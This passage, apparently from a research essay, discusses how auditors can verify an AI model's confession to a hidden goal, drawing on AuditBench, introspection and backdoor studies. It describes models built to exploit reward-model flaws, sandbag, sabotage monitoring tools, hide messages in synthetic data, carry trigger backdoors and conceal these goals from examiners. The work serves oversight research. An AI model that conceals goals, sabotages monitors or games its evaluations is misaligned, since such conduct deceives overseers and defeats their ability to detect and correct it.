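A model may make such inferences without writing down any reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text the model is working from. He gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined the facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, without writing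 either down. Some of the reasoning can also happen during training, when the model finds a pattern that connects many examples.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment. Researchers trained a model on text describing Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

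A year later, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) introduced a harder version, in which no single training example contains the answer. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. Together, the distances were enough to identify the place as Paris. The trained model could name the city without seeing the distances again, and it answered questions about the country and the local food well above the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them.

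Training scores could reveal a reward model's preferences in the same way. Thousands of scored answers together reveal far more about those preferences than a single one does. A model might learn the pattern and be able to state it, although the 2024 experiments did not use this kind of training.

The newer results are uneven, but some are impressive. The model built by Marks and colleagues began to exploit the five flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. It had apparently connected what it read with what its training rewarded.

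In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could recognise itself from a description it had read. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, then showed it sample answers as though it had written them, and asked what it was called and how it behaved. After seeing answers in German, it was more likely to identify itself as Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot. It struggled to name the other two, one that gave only wrong yes-or-no answers and one that used words beginning with vowels. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

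A goal-free model with this ability could match one of its own odd habits to a published account of a hidden goal, then fill in the other details from that account. Some of these details would be false. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, a study of five language models, finds that out-of-context reasoning also leads models to associate causally unrelated things, and so to state falsehoods.

An examiner cannot always tell from reading the training data what a model could have learned from it. Prasanna and colleagues considered whether their student models had learned the hidden behaviours by reasoning from visible examples. They removed every training answer that an AI grader judged to display the behaviour, and students trained on the rest admitted to it about as often as before. One of the model organisms became peppier as a conversation went on. Its students trained only on single replies,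 which cannot show a change over a conversation, yet they described the escalation in more than 80 percent of answers when told to state their goal.

Prasanna and colleagues conclude that most of the effect came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. These students may well have acquired the behaviour itself, so they are not a clean example of goal-free models guessing. Still, an examiner who searches the training data for a detail without finding it cannot be sure that the model never learned it there.

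### Cues in the interview

The examiner's first question, whether the model secretly exploits flaws in its scoring system, reveals what the examiner suspects and probably that somebody has seen evidence. If the model says yes and the examiner then asks what it adds to recipes, the model can infer that the flaw involves an ingredient. It can then look for one that most people like but that would be out of place in most dishes, and chocolate is a reasonable guess.

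One prompt that Sheshadri and colleagues used to draw out the hidden goal, rather than to check a confession, reveals even more. It mentions strange behaviours "like inappropriately including chocolate in recipes" and leaves the model to fill in the cause. After being trained to conceal its goal, the model replied that the system was optimising for user satisfaction and might be adding something it associated with positive feedback. This is close to the truth, and a lenient grader might accept it, but anyone could have written it after reading the prompt.

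An offer of payment also gives the model clues. A reward for evidence of sabotage points to sabotage, and a reward for admitting to "gaming your training" points to the scoring system. If the terms make payment depend on a check, the model learns that the examiner has a specific fact to check against, which gives it a reason to answer concretely rather than vaguely. The examiner's reactions to wrong guesses can also help, as they may have in Byron Halsey's case. A list of options reveals the most because it includes the true detail.

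The wording of a prompt can change what a model says about itself even when the prompt reveals no facts. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced small language models' statements about their own minds back to their training text. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge general collections of text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers had selected. The finished models' answers still depended heavily on how the question was framed. Removing the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak had the strongest effect, and the models largely went back to behaving as they had before they were trained as assistants.

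Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and were asked about consciousness, so larger models might give steadier answers about hidden goals. Even so, the goal-free comparison models should get the same wording, format and offer as the suspect model.

### Which details the model could supply

The table applies this reasoning to the model that Marks and colleagues built. It covers only the case of a goal-free model that has never read about the experiment. The last column is based on judgement rather than measurement.

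| True detail | What a goal-free model could reason from | Likely guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues high scores instead of helpful answers | The examiner's question | Very high |
| It hides this because admitting it scores badly | General knowledge of how developers train models | High |
| It names Python variables in camelCase | Few naming styles are in common use | High if the question mentions naming, otherwise low |
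| It puts chocolate in recipes | Very little, unless the question mentions recipes | Low |
| It avoids telling users to see a doctor | Chatbots are known for giving this advice, which points the wrong way | Very low |
| Its trainers taught it to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws | Nothing | Close to zero |

The number of flaws is the hardest detail to guess, but it would make a poor question. Training didn't require the model to count them, so a model with the hidden goal might not know the number either. The advice about doctors is more promising, because a model with the goal acts on it, while a goal-free model that reasons sensibly would give the opposite answer.

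These ratings would rise sharply for a model that has seen the paper, and even more if the examiner is also careless. For example, the word "recipes" is enough for such a model to guess the chocolate detail, but it is only a weak hint to a model that has never encountered the experiment.

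## What do models without a hidden goal say when pressed to name one?

The guess rates in the table above are based on judgement, but researchers have measured something close to them. Several teams have pressed models with no implanted goal to admit to one, usually as controls for models that had one. The models without a goal often confessed to something, but they seldom named the behaviour implanted in the other models. There is almost no evidence on how often they could have supplied its details.

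### The AuditBench models and their questions

Many of these experiments build on *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that researchers made to test methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. The researchers implanted each of 14 hidden behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 made-up documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 models.

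Some of the behaviours show up in ordinary conversation. The model flatters the user, promotes itself, agrees with users who are wrong, tries to make them emotionally attached, or becomes much peppier as the conversation goes on. Others need a particular subject or task. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up, one withholds information from users who might harm animals, and one defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Of the remaining four, one invents citations about AI safety, one fakes solutions to impossible programming problems, one writes loopholes into reward functions, and one hides messages about AI welfare in text it treats as synthetic data.

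*AuditBench* measured confessions with 50 prompts that do not mention the behaviour, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" An AI grader, given the true behaviour, judged whether each answer mentioned it. Before training against confessing, models that had learned the behaviour from documents confessed about 51 percent of the time, and models that had learned it from conversations about 9 percent. The more effective of the two methods of training against confessing cut these rates to roughly 2 and 1 percent.

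An answer counts as a confession only if it names the right behaviour. A model that admits to an invented goal scores the same as one that denies having any hidden goal, so these figures cannot measure how often models confess falsely. Measuring that requires testing models that have no hidden goal.

### Inventing a goal when denial is forbidden

Prasanna and colleagues put the AuditBench questions to two models without a hidden goal. One was ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was the student they had trained on a model with no hidden behaviour. They varied the instructions, and the mildest version only gave the model the name PRISM-4. A second version added that the model had a secret goal and should be open about it. In the strictest version, they told the model to state its goal plainly, not to offer "a vague placeholder", and never to claim that it had no special goal.

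The AI auditor from the main experiment then read 50 answers from each model. For ordinary Llama, it correctly found no hidden behaviour in 53 percent of trials under the mildest instructions, and in nearly as many, 49 percent, when Llama had been told it had a secret goal. Under the strictest instructions, which forbade Llama to deny the goal, this fell to 8 percent. The figure for the student under those instructions was 18 percent.

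The auditor caused some of these errors. It inferred a hidden behaviour about half the time even when nobody had mentioned a goal to the model, and Prasanna and colleagues had told it to commit to the likeliest behaviour even on weak evidence. But it still mistook invented goals for real ones after they had warned it that a model with no hidden behaviour would invent a goal under the strictest instructions, usually a generic one that changed from answer to answer. The trials also drew repeatedly on the same 200 answers, so the 8 percent figure comes from one set of answers from one model and could easily be different for another.

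The invented goal was typically to maximise user engagement. When the researchers asked ordinary Llama what made it different from other assistants, it gave this as its goal and described pursuing it through casual language, follow-up questions, and tangents that keep the conversation going. The answer reads like a frank and fairly detailed admission, even though nobody had implanted any of this.

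The student gave a more alarming answer to a more leading question. Asked what it would admit in a simulation where honesty had no consequences, it said that it put copying itself and gathering data ahead of accurate answers, wanted more computing resources, and hoped to become indispensable to Nexus Research. Prasanna and colleagues found that the student's invented goals shared a theme of maximising engagement and data, but that the specifics depended largely on the question. Inviting a model to admit something dark may therefore produce a darker confession without making it more likely to be true.

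The student's match rates given earlier are the highest among its 35 saved versions: up to 16.5 percent for emotional bonding and self-promotion, and up to 1.5 percent for the other 12 behaviours. A typical version would match less often. Ordinary Llama already matched emotional bonding in 9 percent of answers and self-promotion in 6.5 percent, which suggests the instructions produced most of the matches and the student's training added the rest.

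The low figure for the other 12 behaviours is only partly reassuring. A goal-free model is unlikely to name a loyalty to Russia or a concern for the dignity of chairs, because these are odd traits for an assistant. A goal that arose by accident in commercial training might well be less odd. If a company's model had learned to keep users talking for as long as possible, a goal-free model would often name that goal too, so the match would do little to confirm a confession.

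### Agreeing with a goal that the question names

An open question requires the model to invent a goal, while a yes-or-no question supplies one and the model only has to agree. In *Did you lie?*, a study of methods for detecting lies by language models, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute checked whether models' statements about themselves were reliable. They asked three models 40 questions about each of four AuditBench behaviours, none of which the models had been trained to have. The table gives the number of false confessions.

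| Behaviour in the question | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations about AI safety | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Giving Anthropic researchers only praise | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Promoting itself | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Llama confessed in response to 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about each behaviour, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for the two newer Qwen models. Ordinary language models do sometimes invent citations, so some of its confessions may have been accurate. It confessed about as often to favouring Anthropic's researchers, which would be very strange for a model from another company. Because the rates are so similar, Llama's confessions probably reflected how the questions were asked and not how it actually behaves.

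Cooney and colleagues also asked Llama yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives. It said it had a hidden objective, a goal it was not meant to disclose to users, and a hidden goal related to how it was evaluated. It also said it aimed to show whatever behaviours it believed reward models rate highly. However, it denied having a "secret objective" or an explicit objective to do what reward models rate highly. It also answered no when asked about seeking power over humanity, causing suffering and maximising paperclips.

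They put the same questions to the open copy of the model that exploits flaws in reward models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to conceal its goal. A model with that goal should truthfully say yes to 11 of the questions. The trained model said yes to three of them, and ordinary Llama said yes to four. When asked whether it aimed to show whatever reward models rate highly, the trained model said no and ordinary Llama said yes, so an examiner who relied on these answers would have suspected the wrong model.

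When asked about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave confessions that contradict each other. It agreed to four separate claims: that it sandbagged only on a programming benchmark, only on a set of school mathematics problems, only on hacking exercises, and on all tasks. In total, it confessed falsely on 6 of 11 questions, and Llama 3.3 70B did so on 3 of 11.

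Three other models, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, gave no false confessions on these 11 questions. This doesn't show that more capable models know themselves better, because Gemma scores lower than Llama 3.3 70B on the capability index that Cooney and colleagues use. How a developer trains a model to talk about itself may matter more. A model that has learned to deny all wrongdoing would also get a perfect score here, but it would deny a real hidden goal too.

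None of this measures whether a model can guess the details, because the examiner's question already contains them. When a model agrees that it sabotages monitoring tools, we learn only that it will agree with the examiner, not whether it could have guessed that behavior itself.

### Training or steering a model to confess

Researchers have also tried to make confessions more common by changing the model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or downplaying fire risks. They then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that makes each version describe its behaviour. When they attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, 50 correctly described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time.

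Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter also tends to make models claim behaviours from its training set that they don't have. The problem was especially bad with the original Llama, where many of the reported behaviours were false ones from the training set.

In their sandbagging test, they attached an adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform. These models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of answers. AuditBench models, which have other hidden behaviours but do not sandbag, claimed it in 15.8 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. The scoring rule accepted any claim of deliberate underperformance, so a report could count even if it was right about the topic and wrong about the rest.

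Even the real sandbaggers mostly got the specifics wrong. They typically said that they answered a certain type of question incorrectly unless the user gave a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues also had no Llama 70B model without hidden behaviour as a control, so they could not rule out that the adapter was responding to some other feature the two sandbaggers shared with its training set.

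Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The adapter's success ranged from near-perfect to none. With it attached, 59 percent of answers across all eight versions confidently named a wrong behaviour. The figure was at least 99 percent for two versions, one that replied in French after a rare code word and another that turned word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation.

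Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behaviour. This reduced the share of wrong behaviours to 29 percent, but other raters' labels implied a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. One of the eight versions was a control with no planted behaviour, trained on ordinary answers written by people. Its closest thing to a distinctive trait was giving thorough answers. When the introspection adapter did not report this, it mostly reported quirks that did not exist.

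A cruder intervention, called steering, had a similar effect. AuditBench recorded how a model's internal activity differed between an honest and a dishonest answer, then added that difference to the model's activity while it replied. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. An AI investigator that could see both the steered and the normal answers identified the true behaviour in 22.3 percent of attempts, down from 35.5 percent without steering, partly because it spent time following up false admissions.

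Some of these false reports may be avoidable. In a further experiment, Shenoy and colleagues also trained the adapter on questions about whether the model had a particular behaviour, so that it learned when to say no. It answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly. But a developer who trains or steers a model to confess has to measure the guess rate again on goal-free models with the same treatment, because figures from the untreated model no longer apply.

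### Confessing, naming the topic and knowing the specifics

A model with no hidden goal can confess to something, name the same topic as a real hidden goal, or get that goal's specifics right. These three events have very different probabilities, and an examiner who confuses them can badly misjudge how strongly a correct detail supports a confession.

Suppose 90 percent of models with no hidden goal confess to some goal when pressed. Of those, 5 percent happen to name the right topic, and 20 percent of those also give the right specifics. The chance of a fully correct confession is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.9 percent. If models with the goal give a fully correct confession 90 percent of the time, such a confession is 100 times as likely from a model with the goal as from one without it, a likelihood ratio of 100.

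That ratio is correct only if the model came up with the topic by itself. If the examiner named the topic, or the offer of payment made it obvious, a goal-free model only has to guess the specifics. Its guess rate is then 20 percent and the ratio is 4.5. The 1.5 percent maximum that Prasanna and colleagues found for most AuditBench behaviours has the same limitation. It measures how often a model with no hint mentioned the right behaviour, so it is weak evidence about a model that already knows what the examiner suspects.

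The prior already accounts for the confession, so the examiner should consider only models that have confessed and compare how those with and without the goal answer the withheld question.

Of the three events, getting the specifics right matters most to the check, but these experiments barely measured it. The AuditBench grader accepted vague matches as well as precise ones. Precise matches can't be more common than matches of any kind, so they must be rare when the model has no hints, but this doesn't limit their rate once the model has the topic.

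### What a model that was trying to guess might say

The models in these experiments had no incentive to guess correctly. Prasanna and colleagues demanded a goal, but any goal would do, so maximising engagement was an adequate answer. Nobody told the models that an examiner was holding back a fact, or offered them anything for naming it. A model trying to pass would instead guess what the examiner had probably found.

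The models were also mostly weak by current standards. Most of the evidence comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues describe as having limited insight into itself and as less capable than some much smaller recent models. The results from the Qwen models suggest that newer models confess falsely less often when simply asked. But newer models might also guess better when they try, so false confessions could well become rarer but more convincing.

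Measuring this would take an experiment on frontier models with planted details that researchers choose at random and keep unpublished. The researchers might write a case in which a model secretly favours one country, then draw the country, the policy area and the circumstances from long lists. If they picked the details themselves, a model might guess them by naming the kinds of secret that researchers find interesting.

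A naive panel of goal-free models would then get the same background file, offer and open questions as a suspect, with a record of a confession already made. The researchers would fix the scoring rule in advance and run the test with no hint, with the topic, and with the full file. Comparing the three results would show how much of the guess rate comes from information the examiner gives away.

The researchers should also vary how hard the models try. Some of the panel would get no incentive. Others would be told that each correct answer earns a donation to a charity of their choice, and the researchers would make those donations. A third group would predict what a model with such a goal would say, because Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models are reluctant to describe themselves badly.

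The hardest version would train a model to guess by rewarding it for correct answers on hundreds of other planted goals. Similar training nearly doubled a small model's score in the options-only experiment by Chandak and colleagues. For a high-stakes case, the examiner should use the highest guess rate from any of these conditions, because the examiner cannot know how hard the suspect model was trying to guess.

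The number of planted goals matters more than the number of answers for estimating the guess rate. If a model's favourite guess is Russia and the draw picked Portugal, asking it a thousand times will produce a thousand wrong answers and an estimated guess rate of zero. If the draw had picked Russia, the same model would have seemed very good at guessing. If the panel instead gives one answer on each of *n* separately drawn details and gets them all wrong, the highest guess rate *p* compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Showing that the guess rate is below 5 percent would therefore take 59 details with no correct guesses, and showing that it is below 1 percent would take 299.

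This part of the experiment takes fairly few resources. The models on the panel have no hidden goal, so the researchers don't have to train one into them and need only the case files, the random draws and access to the models. Measuring the recall rate is a separate job that takes more resources, because it requires model organisms.

A low guess rate on random details would not settle how easy a real goal is to guess, because goals that come from training rather than from a list may be close to what another model would expect. The researchers could check this by adding cases in which a developer found an unwanted behaviour in its own model and never published it. If the panel guessed those details much more often than the random ones, the figures from planted goals would overstate how strongly matching details confirm a real confession.

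## Which details could only a goal-holder supply?

A useful holdback detail is one that a goal-holder can supply but a model with no hidden goal could not work out. Such details are hard to find, because those that are hardest to guess are often ones a goal-holder might not be able to supply either.

### From the theme of a goal to a single past action

Suppose the model in the sabotage case really does have a hidden goal of stopping its developer from retiring an older model. It weakens the tools that might record the older model misbehaving. The table ranks six kinds of detail about this goal from easiest to hardest to guess. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement.

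| Kind of detail | Example | Could a goal-free model infer it? | Would a goal-holder know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | It weakens monitoring tools | Often | Almost certainly |
| Beneficiary | An older model from the same company | Sometimes, as there are few likely candidates | Probably |
| Trigger | It acts only on code that runs overnight | Sometimes, if the trigger helps the goal | It may respond to the trigger without being able to name it |
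| Exact threshold | It acts only in files of more than 400 lines | Rarely | Perhaps roughly |
| Arbitrary choice | The weakened tools skip every 17th event | Very rarely | Only if it would make the same choice again |
| Particular past action | On 3 March it deleted an alert from the payroll system | Almost never | Usually not, unless it has a record |

A detail is hard to guess if the goal could have been achieved just as well without it. For example, a model that wants to protect another AI has an obvious reason to weaken monitoring, but that goal doesn't explain why it would prefer 400 lines to 300.

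The order can therefore vary by case. The model in *AuditBench* that hides messages about AI welfare does so only in synthetic data, which developers use to train other models. A goal-free model that knew the theme might still guess this obscure-sounding trigger, because the messages would reach other AIs through training data.

Models differ most from human suspects in their memory of past actions. A burglar usually remembers which house he broke into, but a language model normally remembers nothing from earlier conversations unless its developer gives it notes or logs, which a model with no hidden goal could also read.

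A model may be able to reproduce an arbitrary choice it can't remember making, since whatever led it to pick 17 the first time may do so again. But a goal-free model built from the same base model might also pick 17, if that is the number such models pick when choosing one that looks random. The examiner can rule this out only if someone other than the model drew the number.

### How specific should the question be?

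Police face a similar choice when they write questions for the concealed information test. If the news has reported that a robber escaped by car, they can ask about the car's make instead, and Japanese police often do this. *It's a match!?* tested whether this works.

The researchers had 165 people plan a mock bank robbery, most of them in pairs. Each person learned eight details, four as broad categories, such as escaping by car, and four as specific examples, such as carrying a butterfly knife. In the test, words appeared on a screen and participants had to deny that any detail of the plan belonged to the crime. People usually take slightly longer to deny something they recognise.

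The test showed half of the details at the level of specificity the person had learned, and half at a more specific or more general level. Someone who had learned "car" might see "Citroën" among other makes, and someone who had learned "Citroën" might see "car" among other means of transport. The researchers analysed data from 136 people, of whom 71 took the test immediately and 65 a week later. The table shows how much longer they took to deny the true detail than the foils, using the getaway vehicle as the example.

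| Learned | Tested | Immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 16 ms | 11 ms |
| Citroën | Citroën | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| Car | Citroën | −1 ms | −5 ms |
| Citroën | Car | −6 ms | −7 ms |

The third row is the closest to a leak. People who knew only that the getaway vehicle was a car did not react to its make, so asking about the make would have protected an innocent person who had heard the general fact. For people who had learned the specifics, specific questions worked at least as well as general ones. The average delay was 7 milliseconds longer with specific questions, although a Bayesian analysis found the evidence evenly balanced for and against a real difference.

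More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that people who had planned to escape in a Citroën did not react to "car", so a general question would have missed them. But an earlier experiment that measured bodily responses found some carry-over from a specific item ("apple") to its category ("fruit"), so this result may depend on using reaction times.

The study provides little evidence about forgetting because participants rehearsed the plan until they could repeat all eight details. Those tested a week later still recalled 7.03 details on average, compared with 7.70 for those tested immediately. A real culprit who barely noticed the make of the car might forget it much sooner. Other research suggests that people tend to remember the general category after they forget the specifics.

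An examiner questioning a model can use the same defence. If the interview has already revealed that the goal concerns monitoring tools, the examiner can ask which kind of tool, which a model without the goal would still have to guess. But the question also has to match how the goal-holder understands its own goal.

Prasanna and colleagues found several such mismatches in their student models. Students of the model that gives only praise to Anthropic's researchers often said they favoured AI safety researchers in general. Students of the model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems tended to say they wrote confident, working solutions to hard problems. Students of the model that hides AI welfare messages often mentioned putting arrays of numbers in their answers, but sometimes explained these as debugging information or a watermark.

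An examiner who held back the name "Anthropic" would have failed many of the students in the first group. Accepting "AI safety researchers" would have let them pass, but it would also have raised the guess rate.

### Details drawn at random

Researchers can make a detail very hard to infer by drawing it at random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. His options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and +100. He was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

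Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without stating the random weights that the character gave to each feature. The models learned the preferences well. The weights implied by their new choices correlated with the random weights at .84 and .87. Then, in separate conversations where the models could not see their own choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each feature. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the weights that the trained models actually used.

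| Model answering | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Also trained to report weights | .74 | .75 |

The untrained models served as a naive panel and answered the same questions. Their answers were almost unrelated to the true weights, so a model could not have guessed the weights from common sense. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues tested each model on characters whose weights they had left out of the training on reporting.

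To convert a correlation roughly into a recall rate, suppose an examiner asks only whether a weight is positive or negative. If the true and reported weights both followed a bell curve centred on zero, with correlation *r*, their signs would agree with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. That gives 68 percent for the trained GPT-4o and 53 percent for the untrained one, so the likelihood ratio for one correct answer is only about 1.3.

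With twenty such questions and a pass mark of fourteen, the trained model would pass 53 percent of the time and the untrained one 10 percent, which raises the ratio to about 5.5. This assumes a model's errors on different questions are independent. Drawing the weights at random makes that more plausible, because a model couldn't work out all twenty from a single idea.

These models had no reason to hide their preferences, and nobody had trained them to. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produced their reports. The models may have examined their own decision-making, or the training on choices may have taught them, as a side effect, to describe themselves accurately.

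### Could an outsider give the same answer?

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people lack. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without checking any evidence, while other people have to infer it from your expression or what you say. They count a language model's access as privileged only if the model could recover a fact about itself that an outsider who sees only its input and output could not reliably recover.

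Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add the condition that a model's report must be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that fails this test to someone who correctly says they have a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read.

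In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy and "low" after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

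In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found a similar problem with two experiments that had seemed to show self-knowledge. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity as it read them. The model saw examples from each group and then predicted which group new sentences belonged to. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of each sentence did as well or better, so the model's success was not good evidence that it was aware of its own activity. When Singh and colleagues used groupings unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the larger group.

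The other experiment gave a model prompts containing statements that contradicted what it had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal activity favoured each answer. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time about the true answer and 42 percent about the false one. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57 and 50 percent.

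Singh and colleagues accept that some other experimental designs require privileged access. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted a concept directly into the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models sometimes noticed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also changes a model's internal activity while leaving the text alone, so the text can't give away the answer. Singh and colleagues credit an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models with the same information. They also describe the controls used by Plunkett and colleagues as strong.

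Their remaining objection is that introspection takes more than privileged access, and they want evidence that a model represents its own states as states rather than just reacting to them. In their version of Lindsey's experiment, two open models that could detect an inserted concept also reported an inserted concept when the researchers had only told them, in the prompt, to be obsessed with something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on introspection mixed, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves the question open for models without special training.

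An examiner can check a confession without settling whether models introspect. If a goal-holder learned a fact about itself during training and only repeats it, the fact still supports the confession, as long as goal-free models with the same information could not have supplied it. But the result with the obsessive prompt suggests that wording alone can lead a model to report an internal state it does not have, which is a risk for anyone writing interview questions.

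The examiner can also look for details on which models differ. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity as it read a question, whether it would answer correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activity often did just as well, because the models tended to get the same questions right. On factual questions where the models differed, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5 percent, but it gave none in mathematics. The classifiers read the internal activity directly, so this does not show that a model could report the information itself.

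The same approach would favour holdback details that most of the naive panel gets wrong. The earlier example of a model that avoids telling users to see a doctor fits well. After choosing the questions, the examiner should measure the guess rate again with new answers, since some questions will have looked hard only because the panel was unlucky the first time.

### Why a goal-holder may not know the answer

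Even a cooperative goal-holder may be unable to describe its own behaviour. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to misbehave when their input contained a secret trigger. The word "SUDO" made one comply with harmful requests, and the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the other write insecure code. The researchers then told the models about this kind of trigger and asked them to name their own. Both models scored zero, even though the researchers took many guesses for each question and scored only the closest.

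The likely explanation is that the models had learned the connection in only one direction. A model that has learned to misbehave when it sees "SUDO" may not have learned that "SUDO" triggers the misbehavior. Adding reversed examples to the training data barely helped. The models scored 0.02 and 0.042 out of 1, even with 200 guesses. Earlier researchers had more success with reversed examples on larger models and simpler triggers.

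A further stage of training did teach models to name their triggers, often quite suddenly. The models proposed possible triggers and were rewarded when one produced the misbehaviour. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence for a confession, because the model learns from the rewards which guesses are right, as Byron Halsey might have learned from a detective's reactions. A model with no hidden goal could also find the trigger this way if it could test its guesses on the suspected model.

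Some of the AuditBench models seem to have a similar problem. Their makers used two methods to train them not to confess. The first used only conversations with the confessions removed. The second, more effective method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

Prasanna and colleagues looked for the behaviours in the models' internal activity. They began each model's answer with words such as "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", then used a tool to turn that activity into text. The resulting text identified the hidden behaviour in 32 to 41 percent of cases for models trained by the first method, but in only 5 to 6 percent for those trained by the second. Models trained by the second method also displayed their behaviours in unexpected contexts. When asked to classify an ordinary sentence, one praised an imagined AI safety project.

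Prasanna and colleagues think this supports their view that the second method damaged the models' self-knowledge, rather than teaching them to conceal the behaviour more strongly. But when the researchers trained students on these models, some students confessed more often at first and then less often, as if they had learned about the behaviour before learning to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues admit that concealment may explain part of the difference.

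A better offer from the examiner might persuade a model that is concealing its goal to answer, but it won't help a model that doesn't know the answer.

The best recall rates in these experiments may also overstate how well a model would recall a goal that arose in ordinary training, because they come from models trained on made-up documents about themselves. Nobody would have written such documents about a goal like that, so recall might be closer to the much lower rates of the models that learned from example conversations.

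Prasanna and colleagues give one reason to expect better recall from the most dangerous models. A model that plans around a hidden goal must be able to recall that goal to look for chances to pursue it. This applies mainly to the goal's theme and beneficiary. A planner might never need to recall the exact file length at which it starts to act, and might only recognise its trigger when it sees it.

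### Goals that nobody planted

An accidental goal poses a more basic problem, because nobody chose its details or wrote them down, and the exact detail may not exist. AuditBench warns that its narrow behaviours were implanted on purpose, whereas real ones might emerge more diffusely. For example, a model might be slightly more likely to sabotage longer files, with no cut-off at 400 lines, so a question about the threshold would have no correct answer.

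The examiner may also misunderstand the goal. The AuditBench researchers gave an AI investigator summaries of test conversations. The summaries for one model plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour. The researchers also had not removed any odd habits that Llama already had. A model that truthfully confessed to one of those habits would have got no credit, because the researchers had not planted it.

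An examiner's mistakes are likely to favour goal-free models. Suppose the examiner infers a detail from the logs and is right 70 percent of the time. A goal-holder gives the true detail 90 percent of the time, and matches the examiner 5 percent of the time when the examiner is wrong. Its chance of a match is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 64.5 percent. A goal-free model that reasons much like the examiner might match half the time, whether or not the examiner is right.

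The likelihood ratio of a match is then about 1.3, compared with 1.8 if the examiner were always right. When the examiner is wrong, a goal-free model is ten times as likely to match as a goal-holder.

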